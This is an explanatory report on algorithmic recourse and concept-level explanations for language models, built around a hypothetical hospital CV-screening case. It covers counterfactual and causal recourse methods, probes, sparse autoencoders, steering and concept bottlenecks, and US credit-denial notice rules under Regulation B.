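# Concept-Level Explanations and Recourse: Can People Use Them to Change or Contest What a Language Model Does?

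## What recourse and concept-level explanations are

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to get a different outcome from an automated system by changing something they control. A concept-level explanation accounts for a system's output in terms a person can recognise and name, such as a gap in employment or the age of a user, while other explanations list pixels, single words or numerical weights. The two ideas developed largely separately, recourse in work on credit scores and similar statistical models, and concept-level explanations in work on neural networks that classify images. Language models bring them together because they can, for example, sort job applications and give a reason for each result in ordinary words, which the person who receives it may well want to act on.

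In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a language model to screen CVs for a payroll clerk job. The model labels each CV "invite" or "reject" and adds a sentence of explanation, and nobody reviews the result. One applicant learns that the model rejected her because her CV shows a two-year gap in employment and no recent work with payroll software.

The applicant cannot change the gap in her work history, though she could explain it in a covering letter. She could also take a course in payroll software and apply again, but that would take some months and would help only if the course were enough to get her an interview. If the model misread a date and she worked throughout, she has grounds for complaint and needs neither the letter nor the course. The hospital's auditor could run a few hundred old applications through the model twice, with and without a gap, to see whether gaps drive rejections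 and whether the burden falls mostly on women who took leave to raise children. The model's developer could alter the model itself, say by training it to disregard gaps. All three start from the same one-sentence explanation, but its usefulness to each of them depends on things they cannot learn from it, above all whether the gap influenced the output.

### Describing, changing and contesting

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. Because the model doesn't change, the person has to change something it uses as input. Income is actionable, while age is immutable, meaning that nobody can change it or reasonably be told to. In the paper's example, a person refused by a lender receives a list of changes, such as going from five credit cards to three, any one of which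 would bring approval. Ustun and colleagues say explicitly that this list does not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction, so it doesn't explain why the lender refused. A transparent model doesn't guarantee recourse, since even a simple scoring rule can permanently exclude everyone over fifty.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the form of explanation that most recourse research uses. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change for next time, and they argued that counterfactuals could do all three without revealing how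 the model works internally. Later writers have been less sure that one explanation can serve all these purposes, and it is easy to construct cases where it serves only one.

Suppose the hospital rejects anyone without recent software experience and, under a separate rule, anyone without a bookkeeping certificate. The applicant has neither, but the model's explanation cites only her lack of software experience. She takes the course and reapplies, and the hospital rejects her again because she has no certificate. The explanation is true, but it lacks what Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls recourse validity. An explanation has this property if some change to the facts it cites, with the request held constant, would flip the decision.

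Advice can also be useful when it explains very little about the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) also use the example of screened CVs. They imagine an applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can plan around that even if the missing internship mattered much less than the gap in her employment. If she learned instead that she would have got an interview had she been three years younger, she couldn't use that as advice, but it might be the most useful evidence she could receive for a complaint about age discrimination.

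Huang and Grote argue that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both recourse and contesting. Recourse concerns the next decision, while contesting seeks to have a past decision revoked or at least reviewed. The features that a decision-maker may not lawfully or fairly use, such as race or age, tend to be ones that people cannot easily change. A wrong date on file is an exception of sorts, since the applicant can correct it and can also cite it as her ground for complaint. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as sound and wants guidance, whereas someone who contests it suspects an error, which the organisation that holds the evidence may prefer that she not find. Since many counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision, an employer can disclose one that reveals no grounds for complaint.

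Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contesting by what the person believes. A person seeking recourse accepts that the decision fits her present state and tries to change both her state and the decision, for example by becoming a borrower who will repay so that the bank lends to her. If she contests the decision, she believes it was wrong about her from the start. They list the evidence that should make a decision-maker reverse the decision by its own standards. In the hospital case, it would be a false entry in her record, a relevant fact the model never received (perhaps a reference from the payroll office where she spent last summer), or a demonstration that other equally well-supported models would have invited her.

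Counterfactuals are missing from that list. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a strange counterfactual can reveal an error in a case similar to a person's without showing that her own case was decided wrongly. Huang and Grote are more hopeful about some counterfactuals, but they set a lower standard. They hold that information supports contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. They also consider discrimination, where the dependence on race or age is itself the wrong, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the decision-maker's norms and consider only whether it judged the person accurately. On this reading, the two positions mostly fit together, because a counterfactual can be grounds for starting an appeal even though winning it will often take other kinds of evidence.

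Many people outside the research literature also think a decision must be explained before anyone can contest it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of written submissions on the subject, found this view in a number of them, though they gave little detail about what the explanation should contain.

### Who can alter what

From here on, "overseer" means anyone with a stake in checking or correcting a model's behavior. Recourse research usually focuses on one kind of overseer, the person affected by a decision, and gives that person a list of variables to adjust. People can intervene in a language model at more points, and different people have access to different ones.

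| Overseer | What they can alter | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Person subject to the decision | Facts about themselves and how they present them; the decision, through an appeal | Takes a course, rewrites the CV, disputes a date |
| User | The wording of a prompt; a control in the interface, if the system has one | A recruiter rewords the screening question |
| Deployer | The standing instructions, the weight given to the output, the decision itself | The hospital drops gaps as a criterion or re-reads the rejected CVs |
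| Auditor | Test inputs; other people's choices, by way of findings | Compares pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap |
| Developer | The model's internal activity, its training, its structure | Weakens the model's response to gaps |

One person can hold several of these positions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apply for a mortgage is both the user and the person the answer affects. In the hospital case, different people hold these positions, and the applicant never sees the prompt.

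Actionability, the requirement that a recommended change concern something a person can and may alter, therefore depends on who receives the explanation. Suppose a report shows that some pattern in the model's internal activity pushed a CV towards rejection. A developer could use it as a starting point for changing the model, but the applicant could do nothing with it, except perhaps attach it to a complaint. Changing the model is not strictly recourse in Ustun and colleagues' sense, which assumes the model stays fixed. We can still test the explanation the same way, by checking whether the output changed as predicted after someone acted on it.

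### Four kinds of concept-level explanation

The simplest kind is a reason that the model writes. The hospital's explanation is one example, and it resembles the short standard statements, called reason codes, that lenders send to people they refuse credit to explain a main reason for the decision. It takes almost no work to produce, and anyone can read it. But the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it matches the computation that produced "reject". Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. A sentence about an employment gap can be accurate about the CV and sound like a sensible reason even if the output depended on something else.

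A second approach is to experiment on the prompt rather than rely on the model's own account. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) describes one such method, ConceptX. It picks out the content words of a prompt, generates many variants in which some of those words are removed or replaced with neutral substitutes or antonyms, and runs the model on each variant. It then measures how close each response is in meaning to a chosen target, which may be the original response or a quality such as bias. A word's score is the difference between the average closeness of responses with the word in place and without it. If a prompt ends "You are a woman.", the method can estimate how far the word "woman" pulls the answer towards a stereotype, and a user can then edit the prompt accordingly. The "concepts" here are still individual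 words, so a two-year gap that appears only as a jump between two dates would be hard to capture.

The third kind uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. The idea comes from image recognition. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded a network's activations for both, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's dividing line is the concept activation vector for "striped". They could then compute how much the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations move in that direction.

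A probe is a classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to read an open chatbot model's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Few real conversations are labeled with these attributes, so they had language models simulate users with known attributes and trained the probes on the chatbot's activations for those conversations. Their prototype, TalkTuner, shows the current estimate and a confidence percentage beside the chat.

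Probes find only what somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a large stock of features, under a penalty that keeps most features at zero at any moment. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained the autoencoder to minimise

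‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

where *x* is the original activation vector, *x̂* the reconstruction, *c* the list of feature strengths and *α* the weight of the penalty. The features arrive without names. To supply them, another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label, for example "legal terms and court case references". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took the technique to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic, the company behind that model, has since described a way of translating internal activity into whole passages of readable text.

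This kind of label describes what a feature responds to, which may differ from how it affects the output. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) give the example that hot weather increases both ice cream consumption and sunburn, but banning ice cream would not prevent sunburn. They therefore define a concept's impact as the change in the prediction when the concept is removed. An employment gap could be clearly detectable in the activations, yet correlate with rejection across thousands of CVs only because people with gaps also tend to have shorter CVs.

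The fourth kind builds concepts into the model itself. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts from the input, then makes its prediction using only those concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea and applied it to knee x-rays. Their model estimates features such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, then grades the arthritis from these estimates alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one value and see how the grade changes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes this kind of correction from an edit to the raw input, such as sharpening faint dots in a picture so that the detector picks them up.

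Koh and colleagues caution that their edits change the value of a concept inside the model, not the fact in the world, which matters for recourse. If the hospital's screening model had a bottleneck with an entry for "employment gap", a recruiter could switch the entry off. That would correct an error if the applicant had no gap. If she did have one, the recruiter would be choosing to overlook it, and she could not make that change herself.

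Models without a bottleneck allow something similar through steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to strengthen or weaken a concept in its output. The basic version takes the activations *x* at some layer, adds a concept's direction *v* multiplied by a chosen strength *N*, and passes *x* + *Nv* to the next layer. The direction can come from a probe or an SAE feature. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, so whoever runs the model can apply it to a single answer and then remove it. The strength can also be adjusted by degrees, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) claims as an advantage over prompts, where a word is either present or absent.

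Usually only developers can steer a model, because steering requires access to its internals, but an interface can let users do it too. In TalkTuner, a user who sees that the chatbot's estimate of their gender is wrong can click an arrow to pin the right value, and the system steers the model and regenerates its answer. Users can also pin a false value, out of curiosity or to get a better answer. A chatbot's designers can accept that, but an employer has an obvious reason not to let applicants adjust what a screening model infers about them, so an applicant who thinks the inference is wrong will have to ask someone else to correct it.

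## What recourse theory requires of an explanation

Nobody can write out the rule by which a language model sorts CVs, so it is easier to begin with a rule that fits on one line. Suppose the hospital scored applicants for the payroll job like this:

score = 8 + years in post + 5 if certified − 4 if there is an employment gap

and invited everyone who scored at least 10. The applicant has two years in post, no bookkeeping certificate and a gap, so she scores 6.

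The hospital might explain the rejection by comparing her with the average applicant it accepts. That applicant has four years in post and no gap, and counts as 0.2 certified because one in five accepted applicants holds the certificate. The comparison attributes a share of her shortfall to each fact about her.

| Fact | Points lost against the average | Her score if only this changed | Can she change it? |
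|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 4 | 10 | No |
| Years in post | 2 | 7 after one more year | Yes, slowly |
| Certificate | 1 | 11 | Yes |

An explanation that listed reasons by size would put the gap first and the certificate last, or leave the certificate out. But she can't undo the gap, and she would need four more years in post to reach 10, while the certificate alone would get her an interview. The ranking still correctly describes how she differs from the people the hospital invites, and the certificate comes last only because few of those people have one.

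The same thing happens with real credit data. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested SHAP and LIME, two common methods for scoring how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They trained a simple credit model on records of 5,842 people and listed the four top-scoring features for each person it refused. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, the person could not get approved by changing any single listed feature. Dropping the features that nobody can change raised the share of SHAP lists with at least one useful feature only from 22.7% to 29.7%. Even a useful feature can mislead when the list doesn't show which way to change it. In another dataset, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get a loan by changing that income only if they lowered it by at least 581.

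### The nearest different outcome

Wachter and colleagues turned the question "what would have had to be different?" into a search. Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for the *x′* that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is the person's actual data, *f* the model, *y′* the desired score and *d* a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score and the second penalises straying from the real person. The search raises *λ* in steps until the score comes close enough to *y′*. For the distance they suggest adding up the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

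The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the adjusted distance, the search kept the grade averages fixed and proposed different exam scores, but for the Black students in the example it also changed their race to white, which is useless as advice.

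In the hospital case, suppose each extra year and each switch between yes and no counts as one unit of distance, and the desired score is 10. The search then returns "no employment gap" as the nearest counterfactual, because it takes one change and gives a score of exactly 10. This counterfactual is true, although she cannot act on it. The certificate also takes one change, but it brings the score to 11, and the formula penalises the extra point.

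### Actions and costs

Ustun and colleagues fixed this by searching over actions:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *a* is a list of changes, +1 is the desired outcome, and the action set *A*(*x*) contains only changes this person can make. The gap cannot change. Years in post can only increase. The certificate can go from "no" to "yes" but not back, so it is called conditionally immutable. Under these limits, the search recommends the certificate if taking a course is less of a burden to her than working four more years.

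They measure cost by how far a person must move relative to everyone else. In one of their cost functions, going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than going from the 50th to the 55th. Another, meant for audits, measures the largest shift in any single feature, so a cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. They used this second measure to compare two credit models, one trained without anyone under 35 and the other trained on everyone. The median young adult refused by the first model needed a shift of at least 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under the second. Both have recourse in the formal sense, but a person at the 20th percentile of savings will probably not reach the 86th by next year.

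### When one change brings others

Adding *a* to *x* assumes that the other facts don't change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example where this assumption fails. A bank lends if salary plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, which makes $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 meets the threshold exactly. By the paper's measure of effort, the raise takes about half as much as saving the extra $5,000.

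Their version of the search therefore looks for the cheapest intervention in a causal model:

minimise cost(*A*; *x*) subject to *h*(*x*\*) ≠ *h*(*x*), where *x*\* = *F*ₐ(*F*⁻¹(*x*))

*A* is now a set of interventions, *h* is the bank's model, and *F* is a set of equations that say how each fact depends on the others and on the person's own circumstances. The calculation first works backwards from her present facts to the circumstances that produced them (*F*⁻¹), then replaces the equation for whatever she decides to change, and finally recomputes the other facts (*F*ₐ). The result, *x*\*, is the set of facts that would be true of her after the change. The calculation also covers facts that she can't set directly but that can still change. Nobody can choose a credit score, for example, but it may rise with salary or savings.

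A recommendation can also fail because of its side effects. Suppose a second applicant at the hospital is a few months into her first job, so she has no full year in post, and she has no certificate and no gap. She scores 8, and the certificate seems to raise her score to 13. But if she has to leave work to take the course, she will also have a gap, so her score will rise only to 9 and she will be rejected again.

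On a subset of German credit data, Karimi and colleagues found a 32-year-old man whose nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Under their method, he would instead wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people whom the models refused, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort with one model and 65% more with another. They prove that the best intervention never takes more effort than the action read off a counterfactual, but the size of the difference depends on causal equations that they estimated from the data. If such equations are wrong, the advice can fail altogether, according to *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020).

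Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and because one use of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their records. Their reasoning seems right for someone contesting a decision over such an error. Correcting a wrong date in a file doesn't change that person's savings, so they don't need a causal model. But someone who plans to spend six months on a course does, because taking the course could also change their savings.

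### Proving that nothing would work

Some people have no recourse, but a failed search doesn't prove this, because it may have missed an action that works. For the linear models of Ustun and colleagues, a solver can prove that no permitted action works. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of proof to any model. Its method lists the reachable set, which is every state a person could reach through permitted actions, and runs the model on each state. If any state gets the desired outcome, the person has recourse. If the list is complete and every state fails, the method certifies that the person has no recourse. If the list is incomplete and no state on it succeeds, the method abstains.

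Suppose the applicant may reapply within six months, too soon to gain another year in post, and the certificate is worth 3 points instead of 5. She can then reach only two states, with scores of 6 and 9, and both lead to rejection. She has no recourse, so any advice the hospital sends her would waste her time.

Kothari and colleagues used only constraints that nobody would dispute, such as that two more years of account history make a person two years older. Even so, 22.2% of the people refused by a simple model on one credit dataset had no way to be approved. When the search enforced only basic rules, such as that some values can't decrease, about 99% appeared to have recourse. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people refused by another model on the same data. Among models of about equal accuracy, the share without recourse ranged from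 22.3% to 31.3%, so a lender could reduce it by choosing a different model. Developers can also train models to provide recourse. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) added a term to the training objective that favors models for which some reasonable change would bring approval.

The certificate method needs features with a countable number of values and effects that follow with certainty, and it checks only one person at a time. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) removes the one-person limit by certifying whole regions, such as all plausible job applicants, and reports that checking individual people can miss regions where everyone gets the same fixed outcome.

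### From a table of facts to free text

A CV has no fixed list of features, and there is no end to the ways of rewriting it, so nobody can list the reachable set. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the list with a sample. They define the responsiveness of a model at *x* as

*ρ*(*x*) = Pr[*f*(*x′*) ∈ *Ŷ*]

which is the probability that a permitted change, drawn at random, produces an output in a target set *Ŷ*. This needs only the ability to run the model. If 299 sampled changes all fail, for instance, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such changes would work. That is weaker than a certified no, because the one rewrite that succeeds may be among those nobody tried, and the figure depends on how the tester draws the sample.

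The definition also suits language models because it allows for chance. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same CV can get "invite" on one run and "reject" on the next. Cheon and colleagues treat this randomness as part of what follows from a change. One rerun with a better result is therefore weak evidence that a change helped. Here, a changed outcome means that the target output is clearly more frequent over repeated runs with the change than without it, as when the model invites the applicant in 20 of 100 runs on her old CV and in 70 of 100 once the CV includes the certificate. She still has no guarantee of an invitation, since the hospital will run the model only once.

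Someone has to define what belongs in the target set. This is trivial when the only outputs are "invite" and "reject". If a user asks a chatbot whether to apply for a mortgage, however, the target might be any answer that recommends applying, and a person or another model must then sort the answers by a rule fixed in advance. Similarity in wording or general meaning is a poor substitute for such a rule, because two letters to a job applicant can be nearly identical except that one offers an interview, and two rejection letters can share almost no wording.

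In text, a record can also change without the fact it describes. The applicant could type "certified bookkeeper" into her CV without having the certificate, and the model would respond just as it would if she had it. An auditor can use that edit to test the model, but the applicant can't honestly use it, so an edit that changes the model's output isn't recourse by itself. She can, however, honestly present some facts differently even when she can't change them. For example, she might list her jobs by year instead of by month, which would hide a short gap, though the hospital may see this as gaming its system. Kothari and colleagues point out that the same verification can reveal exclusion in lending, if applicants can't change a refusal, and a weakness in content moderation, if people can easily flip one.

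The action set also depends on the overseer. A developer can change the model itself, which violates an assumption behind all the formulas above, that a person's action affects only her own case. If the developer weakens the model's response to employment gaps, every applicant's result may change, including those of applicants without a gap.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

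Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have recently begun to ask for something similar. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work partly by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its findings guide people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and if those decisions have a goal outside interpretability research.

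Orgad and colleagues grade such work on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, meaning how well someone has tested that the action helps. In the hospital case, "experience matters" is vague, while "Get the certificate and you will score 11" is concrete but untested until someone runs the model on the new CV. They rate some techniques for editing facts inside a model high on both dimensions, but say that successful cases remain a small part of the literature. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject, at least one reviewer marked the work as not actionable enough.

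Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most explanation methods do not specify an object of control. The methods reveal something about a model without identifying which part of the system anyone could modify as a result, who may do so, and under what constraints. A domain expert who wants to impose a safety rule, for example, may have no authority to retrain the model. In recourse terms, these methods lack an action set. Counterfactual explanations are among the few kinds that the paper praises for having a clear objective.

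Moshkovitz and colleagues' evidence for this is mostly indirect. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a study with users. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31%. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. About three quarters nonetheless found the methods at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations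 they had misunderstood.

An obvious objection is that understanding has value by itself. The researcher David Bau has defended curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this. They want to judge the field by actionability without requiring every paper to meet that standard at once, and they add that a finding that survives practical use is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that understanding a model may itself be the goal, and they direct their criticism at methods claimed to help particular people. Both replies seem sound, and they narrow the claim considerably. A study of how a model represents dates need not help the applicant, but a sentence that tells her why she was rejected should, because she is likely to act on it.

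### Six tests

The first three tests below come from recourse theory. The others are needed when the system is a language model that several people can alter. In the rest of this report, an explanation supports change to the extent that the action it recommends or plainly implies passes these tests.

| Test | What must hold | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The change alters the outcome | The model invites her clearly more often once the CV shows the certificate |
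| Actionability | This overseer can and may make the change | She can take a course; only a developer can weaken an internal feature |
| Feasibility | The changed case could really occur, at a bearable cost | She can afford the course and keep her job while she takes it |
| Robustness | The change still works after small differences in wording, input, model version or execution | The certificate counts however she words it, and still counts after the hospital updates the model |
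| Side effects | Other outputs stay as they should | A model that disregards gaps still reads dates correctly |
| Advantage | The change works better than simply asking for something different | Weakening the internal feature beats adding "disregard employment gaps" to the prompt |

The sixth test is whether a method that requires access to the model's internals improves on prompting. If it doesn't, it isn't worth the trouble, because a recruiter who dislikes how a language model treats employment gaps can simply tell it so. Credit scoring has no equivalent test, since scoring formulas don't follow instructions. Orgad and colleagues also want methods compared with both prompting and further training, and they complain that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with one another.

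Validity also matters to someone contesting a decision, because a complaint of age discrimination based on a counterfactual fails if changing the age doesn't change the output.

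## What lending notices and the law show about stated reasons

For about half a century, lenders in the United States have had to give people reasons for refusing them credit, which makes refusal notices the longest-running use of concept-level explanations. A notice usually contains a few phrases, such as "delinquent credit obligations" or "length of residence", each naming something the applicant can recognise. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rules, described the notices in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) as a way to expose discrimination, teach people how to improve their credit and let them correct a lender's mistakes. The same short list of reasons therefore has to support both recourse and contesting.

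### What Regulation B requires

A lender's duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details at 12 CFR 1002.9. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant they have a right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Under the rule's text, which the banking forum BankersOnline reproduces, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

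The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and four is the usual maximum. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment. For example, a lender that denies a loan because of the age of the applicant's car must list "age of automobile". But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the CFPB's example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

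So the rule requires faithfulness and little else. It includes none of the six tests for useful advice. A lender can comply by citing a bankruptcy that the applicant cannot undo, or by citing income without saying how much would have been enough.

Some applicants receive a second list. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law on credit files, requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries was one of them. These factors explain the score, but the CFPB does not accept them as reasons for the lender's decision. An applicant could easily mistake either list for instructions.

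### How a score becomes a reason

A scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. To pick reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points with someone else's, and the CFPB's interpretation approves two comparisons. One uses the average points of people who only just passed, and the other uses the average points of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an applicant scores 30:

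| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 18 | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| Card balances | 15 | 18 | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method gives length of residence and late payments, and the second gives late payments and card balances. Both lists comply, although they describe the same refusal by the same scorecard. Neither method checks whether the applicant could reach 50 by acting on a reason. In this case, rising to the average on any single factor would not be enough, because the largest gain, 14 points for late payments, would bring the total to only 44.

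When a model does more than add points, many lenders use SHAP to attribute its decisions to features. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features. A feature's share is the average change in the prediction from adding that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For a plain scorecard, with all applicants as the baseline, the shares are exactly the numbers in the last column of the table. SHAP therefore extends a method that the CFPB already accepts, which helps explain its appeal to lenders. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behavior around the applicant's case and uses the simple model's weights. With either method, software can turn the top-scoring features into standard phrases and print them in the letter.

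### What is in force in late 2026

In 2022 the CFPB applied the duty to AI, telling lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). A year later, in Circular 2023-03, the bureau gave advice on its sample forms.

The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with much of its other guidance, in a notice on 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It argued that guidance should reduce the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that nobody had good grounds to rely on non-binding documents. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026. A trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput,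 2026), describes a new circular on the subject from May 2026, but the description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular, so the column may have confused the two.

The withdrawal left the regulation in place. A lender that denies someone credit based on a neural network's output must still give that person accurate principal reasons for the denial. The National Consumer Law Center has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the old guidance in court, in an article it updated after the withdrawal (NCLC, 2025). The bureau is now less likely to check on lenders, but other agencies may do some of that work. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

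The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, and its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to the notices. But the second rule, of 1 May, removed the reasons for denial from the data the CFPB collects from small-business lenders. Applicants can still get their own reasons, but auditors will have less data for comparing reasons across lenders.

### What a short list of reasons takes for granted

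Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, group refusal notices with counterfactual explanations because both pick out a few features and leave out the rest. This is convenient for lenders, who can use a model of any complexity and keep it secret. Barocas and colleagues argue that such lists help people only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

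Stated reasons rest on the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. But people can't directly raise their income by $5,000. They have to ask for more hours or find another job, and a new job may reset "time with current employer" to zero, improving one reason on the notice while worsening another. Lenders also need a way to compare changes in different features, such as $5,000 more income and two more years at an address. They can use the spread of values in the training data as a scale, but it is the same for everyone, including a carer who can't take on more hours.

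The list also treats each feature as though it affected only the loan decision. Someone who empties a savings account to clear a card balance may get the loan and then miss the rent. For the list to help, the model must also stay the same until the person reapplies, increasing a favorable feature must never lower their chances, and the outcome must be a simple yes or no. But lenders retrain their models, and an approval comes with an interest rate, which may be too high for the loan to be worth much.

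One remedy is for the lender to learn more about each applicant and choose reasons to suit, but Barocas and colleagues point out its drawbacks. To respect people's freedom to run their own lives, the lender would have to ask intrusive questions about those lives or decide for them what counts as reasonable. It would also gain power, since it chooses which true reasons to disclose and nobody outside can check the choice. If it disclosed more to make up for this, it would begin to reveal the model it wanted to keep hidden.

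This argument is about what could go wrong, and it doesn't establish how often that happens. The causal methods described earlier can address some of these problems, at least where someone can write down how one fact affects another, but no search over a model's inputs can address the missed rent.

### Measuring whether a reason can change the outcome

Cheon and colleagues, in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured part of the problem. They call it "reasons without recourse", meaning that the notice lists features whose change would not bring approval. They propose to score each feature by how often changing it works:

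*μ*ⱼ(*x*) = Pr[*f*(*x* + *v* + *z*(*v*)) = target]

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *f* is the lender's model, and *v* is a change to feature *j* alone, drawn at random from all the changes the applicant could make. The term *z*(*v*) is the resulting change to other features. For example, if *v* adds two years of account history, *z*(*v*) adds two years to the applicant's age. A score of 3/4 means three of four permitted changes to the feature would get the person approved, and a score of 0 means none would.

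To use the score, someone has to write down what can change and how, as with the action sets described earlier. Cheon and colleagues collect these constraints from experts in ordinary language and translate them into equations. One example is that an applicant without a savings account can't have a savings balance.

One of their cases shows how different the resulting notice can be. They trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, on a public credit dataset called givemecredit, and looked at one person it refused. The four features with the highest SHAP scores were history of late payments, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), age and number of dependents. The researchers treated three of these as unchangeable, and no permitted change to the fourth would have led to approval. Only two features, monthly income and whether the person had several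 credit lines, had responsiveness scores above zero, and neither was on the SHAP list. The score for credit lines was 1, meaning that any permitted change to that feature would have led to approval.

This person's situation was common, since most of the SHAP and LIME lists in the credit test described earlier had no single feature that could reverse the refusal. SHAP's scores also depend on the choice of baseline, as the scorecard example suggests, and two features equally able to change the outcome can receive different scores.

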